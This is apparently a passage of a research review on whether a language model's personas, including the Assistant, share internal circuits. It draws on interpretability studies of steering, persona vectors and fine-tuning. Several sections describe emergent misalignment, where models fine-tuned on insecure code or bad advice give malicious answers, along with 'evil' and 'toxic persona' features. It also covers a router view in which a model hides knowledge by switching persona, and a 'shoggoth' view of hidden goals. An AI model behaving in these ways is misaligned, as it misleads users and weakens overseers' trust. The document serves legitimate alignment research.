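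Ye and colleagues' masks would be a useful starting point for that comparison. A researcher could zero out, in the full model, the weights that only the introvert's mask keeps, then give both personas the same sums and personality questionnaire. If the introvert became more outgoing but both personas still added correctly, those weights would carry a trait. If only the introvert lost the ability to add, the weights might contain an addition circuit that only the introvert uses, or they might connect the introvert to a circuit that both personas share.

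Murugan's interpretation allows for considerable sharing between personas. The abstract describes personas as "high-level behavioral programs" built on top of lower-level language processing. *Many Are My Names* similarly found that the Assistant and role-play personas share a core set of features.

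## Studies reporting a shared core with persona-specific adjustments

When a persona fails at a skill, the model may have no circuit for that skill, or it may have a working circuit that the persona doesn't use. Isaac Kauvar studied the model's internals during one such failure in the August 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know, called this a big maths problem for grown-ups and suggested playing with blocks. It correctly answered 3√3 when it was told to be a graduate student or given no persona.

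### From "preschool student" to "I don't know"

Kauvar used an *attribution graph*, a map of how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output. The words "preschool student" activate features for preschool-age children, although the prompt mentions neither an age nor the word "child". These in turn activate features for role-playing as a child, some of which respond to children speaking and others to the Assistant playing a part on request. The role-play features strengthen the response "I don't know".

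A steering experiment supports part of this path. When asked its age, the model normally says it is Claude, an AI. When Kauvar strengthened the feature for a child speaking, the model said "I'm 5 years old!"

The refusal also depends on the problem. A feature for things that "cannot easily be solved" feeds into the same path. This feature is also active for the graduate student, who answers anyway, so it can't cause the refusal by itself. The preschooler does answer when asked for the square root of 25, and the feature is inactive in that case. Strengthening it on that problem made the preschooler more likely to refuse.

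This looks like persona-specific control, but the graph covers only the path to "I don't know" and describes no arithmetic features. It therefore doesn't show whether the model found the root and suppressed it or never started calculating it. The Assistant's reply calls the root irrational and gives 3√3 only in its second sentence, so the model may not have simplified the root before the first word of either reply. The square root of 25 doesn't settle the question, because the model could have memorised it.

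A better test would start the preschooler's reply with "It can be simplified to" and check whether the model continues with 3√3. If it did, a researcher could ablate the features the Assistant uses for the same step. The finding is preliminary and concerns a single prompt.

### Kindergarteners who can do calculus

Other models often answer questions that their character shouldn't be able to answer. In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models 1,568 multiple-choice exam questions, ranging from elementary school to A-level, the exams that many British students take at 18. The models answered in six roles, from kindergartener to university teacher. When the prompt only named the role, accuracy was almost the same for all six roles.

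| Model | Accuracy with no role | Average accuracy over the six roles | Accuracy on questions above the role's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.6% | 91.5% | 89.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 85.9% | 85.3% | 81.1% |

These results are hard to explain if each persona has its own maths circuits. Kindergarteners in the training text rarely solve A-level problems, so training is unlikely to have produced calculus circuits just for the kindergartener persona. That persona presumably uses the same circuits as other personas.

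It is also possible that the models did the maths as the Assistant and only added the child's voice. All three reason at length before answering, and another model scored how well this reasoning matched the role's voice. The scores averaged only 1.2 to 1.5 out of 2, even though the roles included a university teacher. But this explanation doesn't imply that the kindergartener has its own maths circuits either.

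The researchers also told the models to reply "idk" to questions beyond the role's level. Gemma's accuracy on those questions fell to 37.2% and Qwen's to 43.4%, while Qwen still answered 92.0% of the questions within the role's level correctly. OLMo hardly changed. A stronger method, which included starting the model's reasoning with a reminder of the role's level, worked on OLMo but also cut its accuracy within that level from 88.1% to 51.1%. The precision of control over a shared skill can therefore vary widely between models.

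*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with languages. A model playing someone who knows no Spanish still processes the meaning of a Spanish sentence in its input, and that meaning can affect what the character says. Having the model write the character's line as the scene's author, instead of playing the character, reduces this effect only slightly.

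### What four characters share with the Assistant

Test scores can't show which internal components two personas share. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov and colleagues counted shared features in Google's Gemma 3 4B across three settings: replying as the Assistant, playing one of four characters (Jamy, a janitor at a CD shop; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; or a dog called Poppy), and writing stories. The 42,500 samples were highly emotional, which the researchers expected to bring out differences between speakers.

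They applied sparse autoencoders at layers 9, 17 and 22 of the 34-layer model. They looked only at tokens likely to carry information about the speaker, namely the tokens between turns, "you" in the user's message and "I" in the reply. They then removed features that were rare, about equally common in every setting, or dependent on the exact wording of the prompt. Of the rest, they kept those that had a consistent effect when used for steering. At layer 9, this reduced 11,755 features to 108.

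They counted a feature as present for a speaker if its share of activation for that speaker was at least half its highest share for any speaker.

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features left after filtering | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Share of them present for a given speaker | 53–58% | 35–46% | 26–35% |
| Present for all four characters | 34 | 30 | 12 |
| Present for all four characters and the Assistant | 24 | 20 | 9 |

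If each speaker's features were a random selection of this size, all five speakers would share about six features at layer 9, two at layer 17 and fewer than one at layer 22. The actual shared core is much larger at every depth. It shrinks with depth because later layers add features for tone and subject matter, such as "gritty" for Jamy and "childlike" for Poppy. This fits Cintas and colleagues' finding that personas differ most in late layers.

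The count leaves out general reasoning machinery. An addition feature that every speaker used equally would be "about equally common in every setting", so the filter would discard it. It might not appear at all, since the prompts contained emotional remarks rather than sums and the researchers didn't look at the tokens where a sum would appear. The true overlap between personas is therefore larger than 24, 20 and 9 features. The fall in overlap with depth applies only to features that help distinguish the settings.

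The shared core includes some of the Assistant's habits. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for all five speakers, including the dog. An early feature for being a language model was active in 47% to 98.9% of samples, depending on the character.

The Assistant and story settings had only 1, 7 and 4 features in common at the three layers, compared with 30, 44 and 24 for the Assistant and role-play. Part of this contrast comes from the filter, which measured how evenly a feature was spread over the Assistant, the four characters and the stories. A feature equally common for the Assistant and the four characters survived only if it was less than about a sixth as common in stories. The filter therefore tended to remove the features that story characters shared with all the others.

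It can't explain the whole contrast, because it would have kept any feature that only the Assistant and the story characters shared, and there were very few of those. Steering gave a similar result. The researchers found six features for the Assistant's traits, such as offering help or reassurance. Strengthening them changed how role-play characters behaved, but only one of the six affected characters in stories. A villain that the model plays may therefore be controlled differently from a villain in a story it writes.

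Steering also showed that features typical of one speaker affect other speakers. Between 94% and 100% of the tone features, depending on the layer, had a consistent effect on the Assistant. The rest of the network responds to "childlike", for example, which is typical of Poppy, even when the Assistant is speaking. For features that introduce a subject, such as dogs or teaching, the share with a consistent effect fell from 100% at layer 9 to 71% at layer 22. However, the steering was strong, and 40% to 72% of random directions also passed the test for a consistent effect. Their effects were mostly hard to classify, and none of them brought out the Assistant's traits.

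Two features at layer 9 help switch the model between the detached Assistant and an immersed character. One was active in 7.7% of Assistant samples and in over 90% of every role-play character's samples. When the researchers suppressed these features, an elven archivist began to talk like the Assistant playing an archivist. Different characters therefore also seem to share some control mechanisms.

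Danilov and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with separately trained autoencoders. The number of features common to all five speakers again fell with depth, from 45 to 17 to 10. The Assistant shared 45, 27 and 34 features with role-play characters but only 0, 2 and 4 with stories.

### Emotions belong to whoever is speaking

The Assistant shares some representations of emotion with story characters. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations for that emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions.

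These vectors came from fictional characters, but they changed the Assistant's choices. The researchers asked the Assistant to choose between pairs of activities and rated the activities on the Elo scale used for chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

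The researchers then tested whether the model represents the Assistant's emotions differently from other speakers' emotions. They generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and chose each speaker's emotion independently, so that an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. They calculated two sets of vectors for each speaker's emotions, one from that speaker's own turns and one from the other speaker's turns.

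The vector for the human's fear while the human speaks was very similar to the one for the Assistant's fear while the Assistant speaks. The vectors for the other party's emotions also matched. But the vectors for the speaker's emotions were nearly at right angles to those for the other party's. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the human and the Assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model seems to have one set of emotion vectors for whoever is speaking and another for the other party, and neither set is reserved for the Assistant.

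So a model can keep two characters' emotions apart just by tracking whose turn it is, without separate circuits for each character. This is compatible with the small overlap that Danilov and colleagues found between the Assistant and stories, because their filter would have dropped an emotion feature common in all settings.

Emotions aren't skills, and similar vectors don't prove that the same circuits produce or use them. But emotions are part of what makes characters different, so one might have expected them to be more specific to a persona than arithmetic is.

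### How a persona changes an answer

Poonia and Jain found that a persona's description influences a model's answers through early MLP layers and then middle attention heads. They gave small models, mainly Llama 3.2 1B, about 14,000 exam questions and changed one word of the instructions so that the model answered as a "good student", a "bad student" or one of 14 other personas. On average, negative descriptions lowered the probability of the right answer by only about a quarter of a percentage point compared with positive ones.

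They then took questions that one student got right and another got wrong, and copied the output of one component at a time from the correct run into the incorrect one. The largest effects came from MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11. For the first MLP layer, copying the output only at the word that describes the student worked almost as well as copying it everywhere. The persona's influence therefore seems to start at that word.

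A control signal would spread from the description in this way, but the method can find only components that behave differently for the two students. If a component does the same thing in both runs, copying its output from one to the other changes nothing. The method would therefore miss a circuit that both students used in the same way to work out the answer, just as Danilov and colleagues' count misses a fully shared feature.

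*Tracing the Persona Circuit* divides role-play into three steps. The model gathers clues about the requested character, combines them into a stable intention, and turns that intention into words. In long conversations, characters often drift back towards the default Assistant because the intention is present but too weak to override it. Strengthening the intention made characters more consistent and largely preserved general reasoning. Reasoning should have suffered more if a stronger character meant switching to separate, less practised reasoning circuits.

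### Three hypotheses about persona structure

Beckmann and Butlin organise the evidence on personas around three hypotheses. The first is that gateway features, the directions that open access to existing circuits, affect behaviour in nearly every context. Steering along these directions works best in the middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones, as expected if the features must act before the model uses those circuits.

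The second hypothesis is that these directions form a *persona space*, in which a few coordinates describe a character. The evidence comes from the 275 roles that Lu and colleagues used to find the Assistant Axis. Four directions account for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The third hypothesis is that the space contains stable regions that the model tends to settle into and is hard to move out of. Beckmann and Butlin are most confident about the Assistant's region. They also see evidence of regions for an "evil" persona and for Aura, their name for a persona that claims to be conscious.

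None of the three hypotheses specifies whether each persona has separate capability circuits. A gateway could lead to circuits that all personas share or to circuits that only one persona uses. Four coordinates are too few to implement a skill, but they could be enough to select between separate circuits that implement it.

In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B drifts from the Assistant persona to one called Aura. They kept the model near the Assistant persona while it wrote its replies, but not while it read the user's messages. While it read those messages, its activations along the Assistant Axis were almost the same as in the original conversation. At least along this direction, the model seems to read a message in much the same way whichever persona will answer it.

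In the other experiment, they shifted the model's stored representations of its own earlier replies by about 15% along the axis, then asked "who are you?" ten times. Every time, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited model called itself a language model. A persona apparently persists in part because attention heads attend to traces of it in earlier replies. These experiments are preliminary, but they suggest that a small change to the control signal is enough to change the persona.

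### Representations that depend on the persona

Some representations change with the persona, which is evidence against simple sharing. In *representation engineering*, researchers usually extract the vector for a trait, such as assertiveness, while the model is speaking as the Assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that extracting the same traits under other personas gives different vectors, and that the differences are consistent across traits and personas. They also correspond to differences in how well the vectors steer the model and detect the trait.

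This counts against the version of full sharing in which a persona changes only the wording of an answer, but it is weaker evidence that each persona has its own skills. An assertive pirate and an assertive librarian do different things, so their vectors should differ even if both use the same circuits. A sum has the same answer for both, so extracting a vector for "carry the one" under each persona would test more directly whether they share reasoning circuits.

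Personas can also use the same representation to encode different preferences. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that encodes how much the model prefers a task. When the model plays the Assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but it is strongly active for phishing when the model plays an evil persona. This result is consistent with shared circuits under persona-specific control.

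Beckmann and Butlin also cite Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a direction representing whether a claim is true depends on the persona too. If this held generally, a persona could reason from different facts and give wrong answers even if the shared circuits worked correctly.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much less change. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical personas and used a linear probe to measure whether the model represented statements as true. The false statements included some that the character would have believed, such as, for Darwin, that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and others on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

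The model answered every question about its identity in character. For all 15 personas, the probe also scored falsehoods the character would have believed as closer to true than other falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that prompting changes what the model says but has little effect on what it represents as true.

The results didn't change much when they used a method that places the statements in the model's own reply instead of the user's message. This matters because Beckmann and Butlin's experiment suggests that the persona is barely active in the user's message. For prompted characters, the model's representation of the facts seems to stay mostly the same while the character says something else. This still conflicts with Lampinen and colleagues' finding, and the difference may depend on how the researchers induce the persona.

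### The missing ablation

Nobody appears to have published the direct test, which is to ablate a reasoning circuit and compare the damage under several personas. The closest study, *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), instead looked for the attention heads that produce a persona and checked whether removing them harms other abilities.

The researchers used six personas, including an evil one, a humorous one and a helpless "loser". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same three attention heads in layer 20 contributed most to all six. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also had three such heads, in layer 14. The researchers then prompted Qwen to adopt the personas and set the outputs of its three heads to zero, then did the same to similar heads in two other layers. The personas faded quickly, but zeroing random heads didn't have this effect. The text stayed coherent and scores on the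 MMLU exam held steady. Zeroing the layer 20 heads also didn't harm the model's ability to follow instructions.

So a few heads can control the expression of several personas while contributing little to the model's knowledge. The MMLU result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, though, because the test can evidently miss serious damage. In the same study, strong steering with most personas changed MMLU scores by no more than 0.5%, even when the model's ordinary text had become incoherent.

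The separation is also less clean for harmful personas. When Izawa and colleagues amplified harmful personas, steering through the selected heads sometimes lowered MMLU scores and impaired instruction-following more than steering the whole residual stream did. They suggest that the circuits behind harmful responses partly overlap with those for factual reasoning. In two larger models, such heads were spread over several layers.

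*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a group of attention heads for each of three components of logical reasoning. Ablating all three groups together reduced accuracy on made-up logic problems almost to zero in every model tested. A researcher could run the missing half of the experiment by repeating this ablation while the model plays a physicist, a pirate and the Assistant, and comparing how much accuracy drops for each persona.

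The researcher would need to ablate whole groups of heads, and ablating only one group might not be enough because heads in the other two could compensate. Danilov and colleagues had the same difficulty with features. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was connected to, so they relied on steering.

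## What fine-tuning a persona changes inside the model

Prompting a model to play a preschooler doesn't change its weights, so the model can only play the character using circuits it already has. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, does change the weights, so it could create new circuits. If any persona has its own circuits, it is most likely the Assistant, because developers train it far more than any other character.

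### The argument that training reuses personas

Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly adapts what pretraining built. In their *persona selection model*, each post-training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, and training on it makes the Assistant more like someone who would give the answer in the example.

They give three reasons to expect reuse. The mechanisms that a pretrained network uses to model people pursuing goals are flexible enough to model an assistant too. Post-training also requires little that these mechanisms can't already do, since nearly all the examples are dialogues in which the Assistant acts as a helpful, knowledgeable person might. Finally, they think deep learning tends to adapt an existing mechanism rather than build a second one, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates.

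The forelimb analogy is imperfect because whales and bats have separate bodies, while a model's personas all run on one set of weights. If post-training modifies a shared circuit to suit the Assistant, the pirate persona will use the modified circuit too. The claim about deep learning is less certain than the others because Csordás and colleagues' networks learned addition twice. But those networks started from scratch, and reuse should be easier when a working circuit already exists.

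Marks and colleagues are unsure whether personas account for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour. On the *operating system* view, the network is a neutral simulator and only its characters have goals. On the *shoggoth* view, the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. On the *router* view, which lies between these, post-training can add a simple mechanism for choosing which persona the model uses, and its choices may serve a goal that no persona has.

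They illustrate the router with a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, no character is lying, and the knowledge disappears from the model's replies even though the network still has it.

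None of these views implies that personas have separate circuits for arithmetic. A router would be a kind of persona-specific control, and even a shoggoth and its mask could use the same addition circuit.

### Persona features that predate the Assistant

Comparisons of models before and after post-training support the idea that personas reuse the pretrained model's features. Marks and colleagues report that a sparse autoencoder trained on a pretrained model usually still works on the post-trained version, so most features seem to keep their meaning. In one study they cite, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. These features often concern refusals, false information or the markers that separate the user's turns from the Assistant's.

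Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than features learned from scratch. If so, researchers would mostly find reused features even in a model that had learned many new ones. The 1% may not be a small amount either, since in a dictionary of 100,000 features it would be 1,000, which could be enough for several new skill circuits.

Other evidence comes from *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. The vector for "evil" is the difference between the model's average activations when prompted to answer maliciously and when prompted to answer harmlessly. Marks and colleagues describe work by Runjin Chen and others (2025), who found that adding such a vector to the activations produces the trait. System prompts, examples in the prompt and fine-tuning data could all shift a model along the same vectors.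 Training a model to be evil therefore seems to act partly through the same vectors as asking it to play someone evil.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the origin of persona vectors in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. A partly trained model can't follow an instruction to be evil, so the researchers had it continue text about a character who intends to cause harm. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The "evil" vector reached full strength early, after about 12 billion tokens, while the "humorous" vector had barely emerged by the end.

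The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they still steered the fully post-trained model. Post-training made some traits harder to bring out. Most of this change came from training the model on preferences between answers, and the reinforcement learning that followed added little.

The Assistant Axis also exists before post-training creates the Assistant. Lu and colleagues found that the main directions separating roles in Gemma 2 27B were nearly identical before and after post-training. Some of this similarity may come from the text used in the comparison, because both versions of Gemma were given the same role-play text, which the post-trained version had written. In pretrained models, the axis favours helpful humans such as consultants and coaches over spiritual characters.

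These are all controls over character, and a vector for "evil", for example, doesn't perform arithmetic. They make it likely that post-training adjusts existing persona controls, but the circuits that perform arithmetic could still have changed.

### How narrow training changes the whole character

In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. According to the persona selection model, the bad behaviour spreads because someone who slips vulnerabilities into other people's code is probably malicious in other ways.

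This explanation is easy to give in hindsight. Careless programmers also write insecure code, so the theory could also have explained a model that stayed friendly. Marks and colleagues describe a better test, which uses the same training code but changes the prompts so that the user explicitly asks for insecure code. Writing it is then no longer a sign of malice, and the model doesn't become broadly misaligned.

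Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and compared how active its features were before and after. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active, out of a dictionary of 2.1 million, and steered the model with each one.

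The most powerful feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. This is good evidence that fine-tuning acts partly through an existing feature. But the researchers had trained their autoencoder on pretraining data, so it was unlikely to contain any feature that fine-tuning had created. The method could have missed a new circuit working alongside the existing feature.

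Two other findings make it less likely that the model builds a villain from scratch. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice also produced broad misalignment, although a score for each answer carries much less information than a set of example answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training draws on a representation the model already has. They also describe work by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others, who studied fine-tuning with as little as a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix. An adapter is a small set of added weights. A rank-one adapter computes a single number from the activations and adds one fixed direction, scaled by that number, to the matrix's output. This is enough to strengthen or weaken something already in the model but far too simple to contain a villain's goals and plans.

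*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. After the models were fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, 17% to 35% of their answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, and features for refusing requests and being an assistant became less active.

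Steering a well-behaved version of Gemma 3 27B with a single feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, a higher share than any of the fine-tuning had produced. Only about a fifth of the features that the researchers picked for their meaning had this effect, and features picked at random from those that had changed most almost never did. A change in a feature's activity therefore isn't enough to show that the feature matters.

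Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. This fits the persona selection model, because a villainous answer suggests that the Assistant is a villain, while a story about a villain doesn't. The machine-written style of the answers could also have contributed to the misalignment.

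A model trained on bad financial advice could learn to behave badly only when advising on finance, or to behave badly in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Soligo and others, who found that training reaches the general solution much more easily, judging by efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules while training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, and none produced clearly better general behaviour at a similar or lower training error. They tested this on only one model and one dataset, but the result fits the idea that changing the whole character is simpler than adding an exception for finance.

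### Emergent misalignment without a single villain

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the explanation that a misaligned model has switched to an evil persona. They measured how far each test question lay from the fine-tuning examples in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model tended to give more evil answers to questions that were closer to those examples. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between a question's distance and how evil the answer was came to −0.73.

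Prompting four models to be evil, rather than fine-tuning them, gave an average correlation of −0.08. This suggests that fine-tuning and prompting work differently, although the correlations ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another.

The direction of misalignment also depended on the training data. In one model, the directions produced by bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular (−0.04). Li and colleagues found that ablating the medical model's misalignment direction lowered its share of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while ablating the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

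So different kinds of bad training don't all select the same bad persona. Wang and colleagues had already found evidence of this, since each of their datasets activated a different mixture of sarcastic, toxic and other features. But a mechanism can still control the persona even if it acts more strongly on prompts that resemble the training data. Li and colleagues' results are evidence against one universal "evil" switch, but they leave open whether the misaligned model uses the skill circuits it had before fine-tuning.

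Flipping a control back should take less training than rebuilding a circuit, so fast recovery suggests, but doesn't prove, that fine-tuning flipped a control. Wang and colleagues brought their measure of misalignment down to 0.1% with 35 training steps on secure code, and to 0.5% with 35 steps on good health advice. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similarly fast recovery in its own models was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

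Recovery can also be incomplete. The model that Wang and colleagues retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one they retrained on secure code. It seems to have kept some of this narrow habit after its general character had improved.

### Old circuits with new parts

Studies of skills show more directly what fine-tuning does to circuits. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how models keep track of objects. The model reads that the apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q and so on for seven boxes, and must then say what box F contains. In Llama-7B, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads that could match the full model's accuracy with the other heads ablated. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

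| Model | Further training | Accuracy of the complete model | Accuracy with only the original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, using an adapter | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Vicuna is the most relevant model to personas because it is Llama fine-tuned as a chat assistant. Llama's original circuit accounts for nearly all of Vicuna's accuracy at tracking objects, so the chat training doesn't seem to have required a new way of tracking them.

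The arithmetic models improved at tracking boxes although they were trained on sums. The original heads did better in these models than in Llama, so training had improved the old circuit. But with only those heads, the models showed less than half of the 16-point gain. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in the arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones, so fine-tuning had also added to the circuit.

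The added heads don't appear to be tied to the training context, since the models fine-tuned on arithmetic used them to answer plain-text questions about boxes. Prakash and colleagues counted every MLP block as part of the circuit, so they couldn't tell whether training had also brought new neurons into use.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues knew exactly what their small models had learned. They trained a transformer to count certain letters in a string, mostly *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting the *a*s and adding one.

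If the model had little earlier training in counting *b*, it used this shortcut and appeared to lose the ability to count *a*. When the learning rate had been low, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a *wrapper* because it changes the output of a circuit that still works.

They also fine-tuned story-writing models to stop using plot twists, then trained them to use twists again. In two of the models, the first fine-tuning had reduced the share of stories with twists to 12%. After 300 steps of retraining, that share rose to 69% in one and 81% in the other. It reached 44% in a model that also started at 12% but whose pretraining data had no twists. Faster relearning is what one would expect if the ability had survived the first fine-tuning.

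Fine-tuning can do more than add a wrapper. In a transformer that Jain and colleagues had built to count the letter *a*, fine-tuning with a higher learning rate changed which letters the model attended to when the data offered no shortcut. Heavy training on a task that existing circuits can't solve is therefore the most likely way to create a new circuit.

### When to reason and how to reason

Some developers use reinforcement learning to train models to work through problems in writing before answering. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training teaches new kinds of reasoning steps or only when to use the ones a pretrained model can already perform.

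They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's written reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a vector to make the pretrained model take that kind of step. They then built a hybrid in which the pretrained model wrote the solution. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

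They scored the hybrid by how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

*gap recovered = (hybrid's accuracy − pretrained model's accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − pretrained model's accuracy)*

For example, if the pretrained model scored 40%, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid would have recovered 30/40, or 75%, of the gap. On three sets of maths problems, the hybrid recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, even though it received a vector on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. The average was 11% for four models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. For a ninth model, trained in both ways, the hybrid recovered about 20%.

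Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation adds new ones. The reinforcement learning result is a problem for the view that personas own separate reasoning circuits. The pretrained models could already take some reasoning steps before the training that produced the persona, so those steps don't belong to it. That training seems instead to have added control over when the model takes them.

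But the hybrid uses the reasoning model throughout, so some of that model's skill may enter through its choice of vectors. New circuits could also account for the roughly one quarter of the gap that remains. For imitation-trained models, the method recovered essentially none of the gap in the two smallest and 15% to 20% in the two largest. These low scores are harder to interpret, because the method may have failed to find good vectors.

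There is also evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model something new. Marks and colleagues cite Donoway and others (2025), who found that small pretrained models could learn to solve difficult chess puzzles, an ability the models apparently lacked before. They also cite contrary evidence from Guo and others, who found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. Marks and colleagues consider it very poorly understood how far post-training only brings out existing abilities.

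The chess result is some evidence that post-training can build new skills, but those skills may not be limited to one persona. To find out, researchers would have to give the model the same puzzles while it plays a persona that wasn't used in the training.

### Skills trained only in the Assistant's turns

Marks and colleagues expect post-training to teach models more from scratch as developers scale it up, but they didn't find that their account became less accurate at predicting assistants' behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Nearly all of this training takes place in the Assistant's turns. A pirate in a novel, for example, never attempts the coding tasks used in training or receives the rewards for them. The best argument for persona-owned circuits is that a circuit formed this way only has to work in the Assistant's turns.

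This could happen in a single neuron. A feature for "the Assistant is speaking" would be active throughout the training, so a new neuron could come to rely on it as if it were a constant. In an invented example, the neuron fires when its total input exceeds 4, the right kind of problem adds 3, and the Assistant feature adds 2. The neuron then fires on such a problem when the Assistant is speaking (a total of 5) but not when the pirate is (a total of 3).

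Training wouldn't correct this dependence, because the pirate's failure never counts as an error. Methods designed to isolate a skill reward such dependence, but ordinary training doesn't, so researchers have to measure how strong it is.

Even a strong dependence on the Assistant feature might only mean that the Assistant is the one persona that triggers the circuit. In that case, if a researcher added the missing 2 by hand, the pirate might solve the problem while still talking like a pirate.

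A circuit that only the Assistant can use would fail under other personas even if its trigger were supplied. It might need intermediate results that only the Assistant writes down, or produce its answer in a form that only the Assistant's later features can turn into words. Only this kind of circuit belongs to a persona in a sense that goes beyond the persona controlling whether it runs.

| Experiment | Only the Assistant triggers the circuit | Only the Assistant can use the circuit |
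|---|---|---|
| Ablate the circuit | The Assistant loses the skill and the pirate is unaffected | The Assistant loses the skill and the pirate is unaffected |
| Supply the trigger while the pirate speaks | The pirate gains the skill | The pirate still lacks the skill |
| Give the pirate a little practice | The pirate learns unusually fast | The pirate learns about as slowly as in a model without the circuit |

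Ablation alone can't separate these cases, because the pirate wasn't using the circuit in either one. The ownership score would be high in both.

Some effects of post-training reach beyond the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user was about to flip a coin to choose the model's task. Heads meant solving a dice probability problem, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it systematically favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the pretrained model usually gave each outcome about 50%.

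So the Assistant's preferences affected text the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. But its habit of answering requests didn't carry over in another test. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file. Preferences also aren't skills, so neither result shows whether a skill learned through reinforcement learning would carry over.

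The experiment in which models answered A-level questions while playing kindergarteners is closer to the right test, since in every role the models could evidently use whatever post-training had added to their exam skills. But the models played these roles in the Assistant's turns, so a circuit that depends on the marker for the Assistant's turn would have worked for the kindergartener too.

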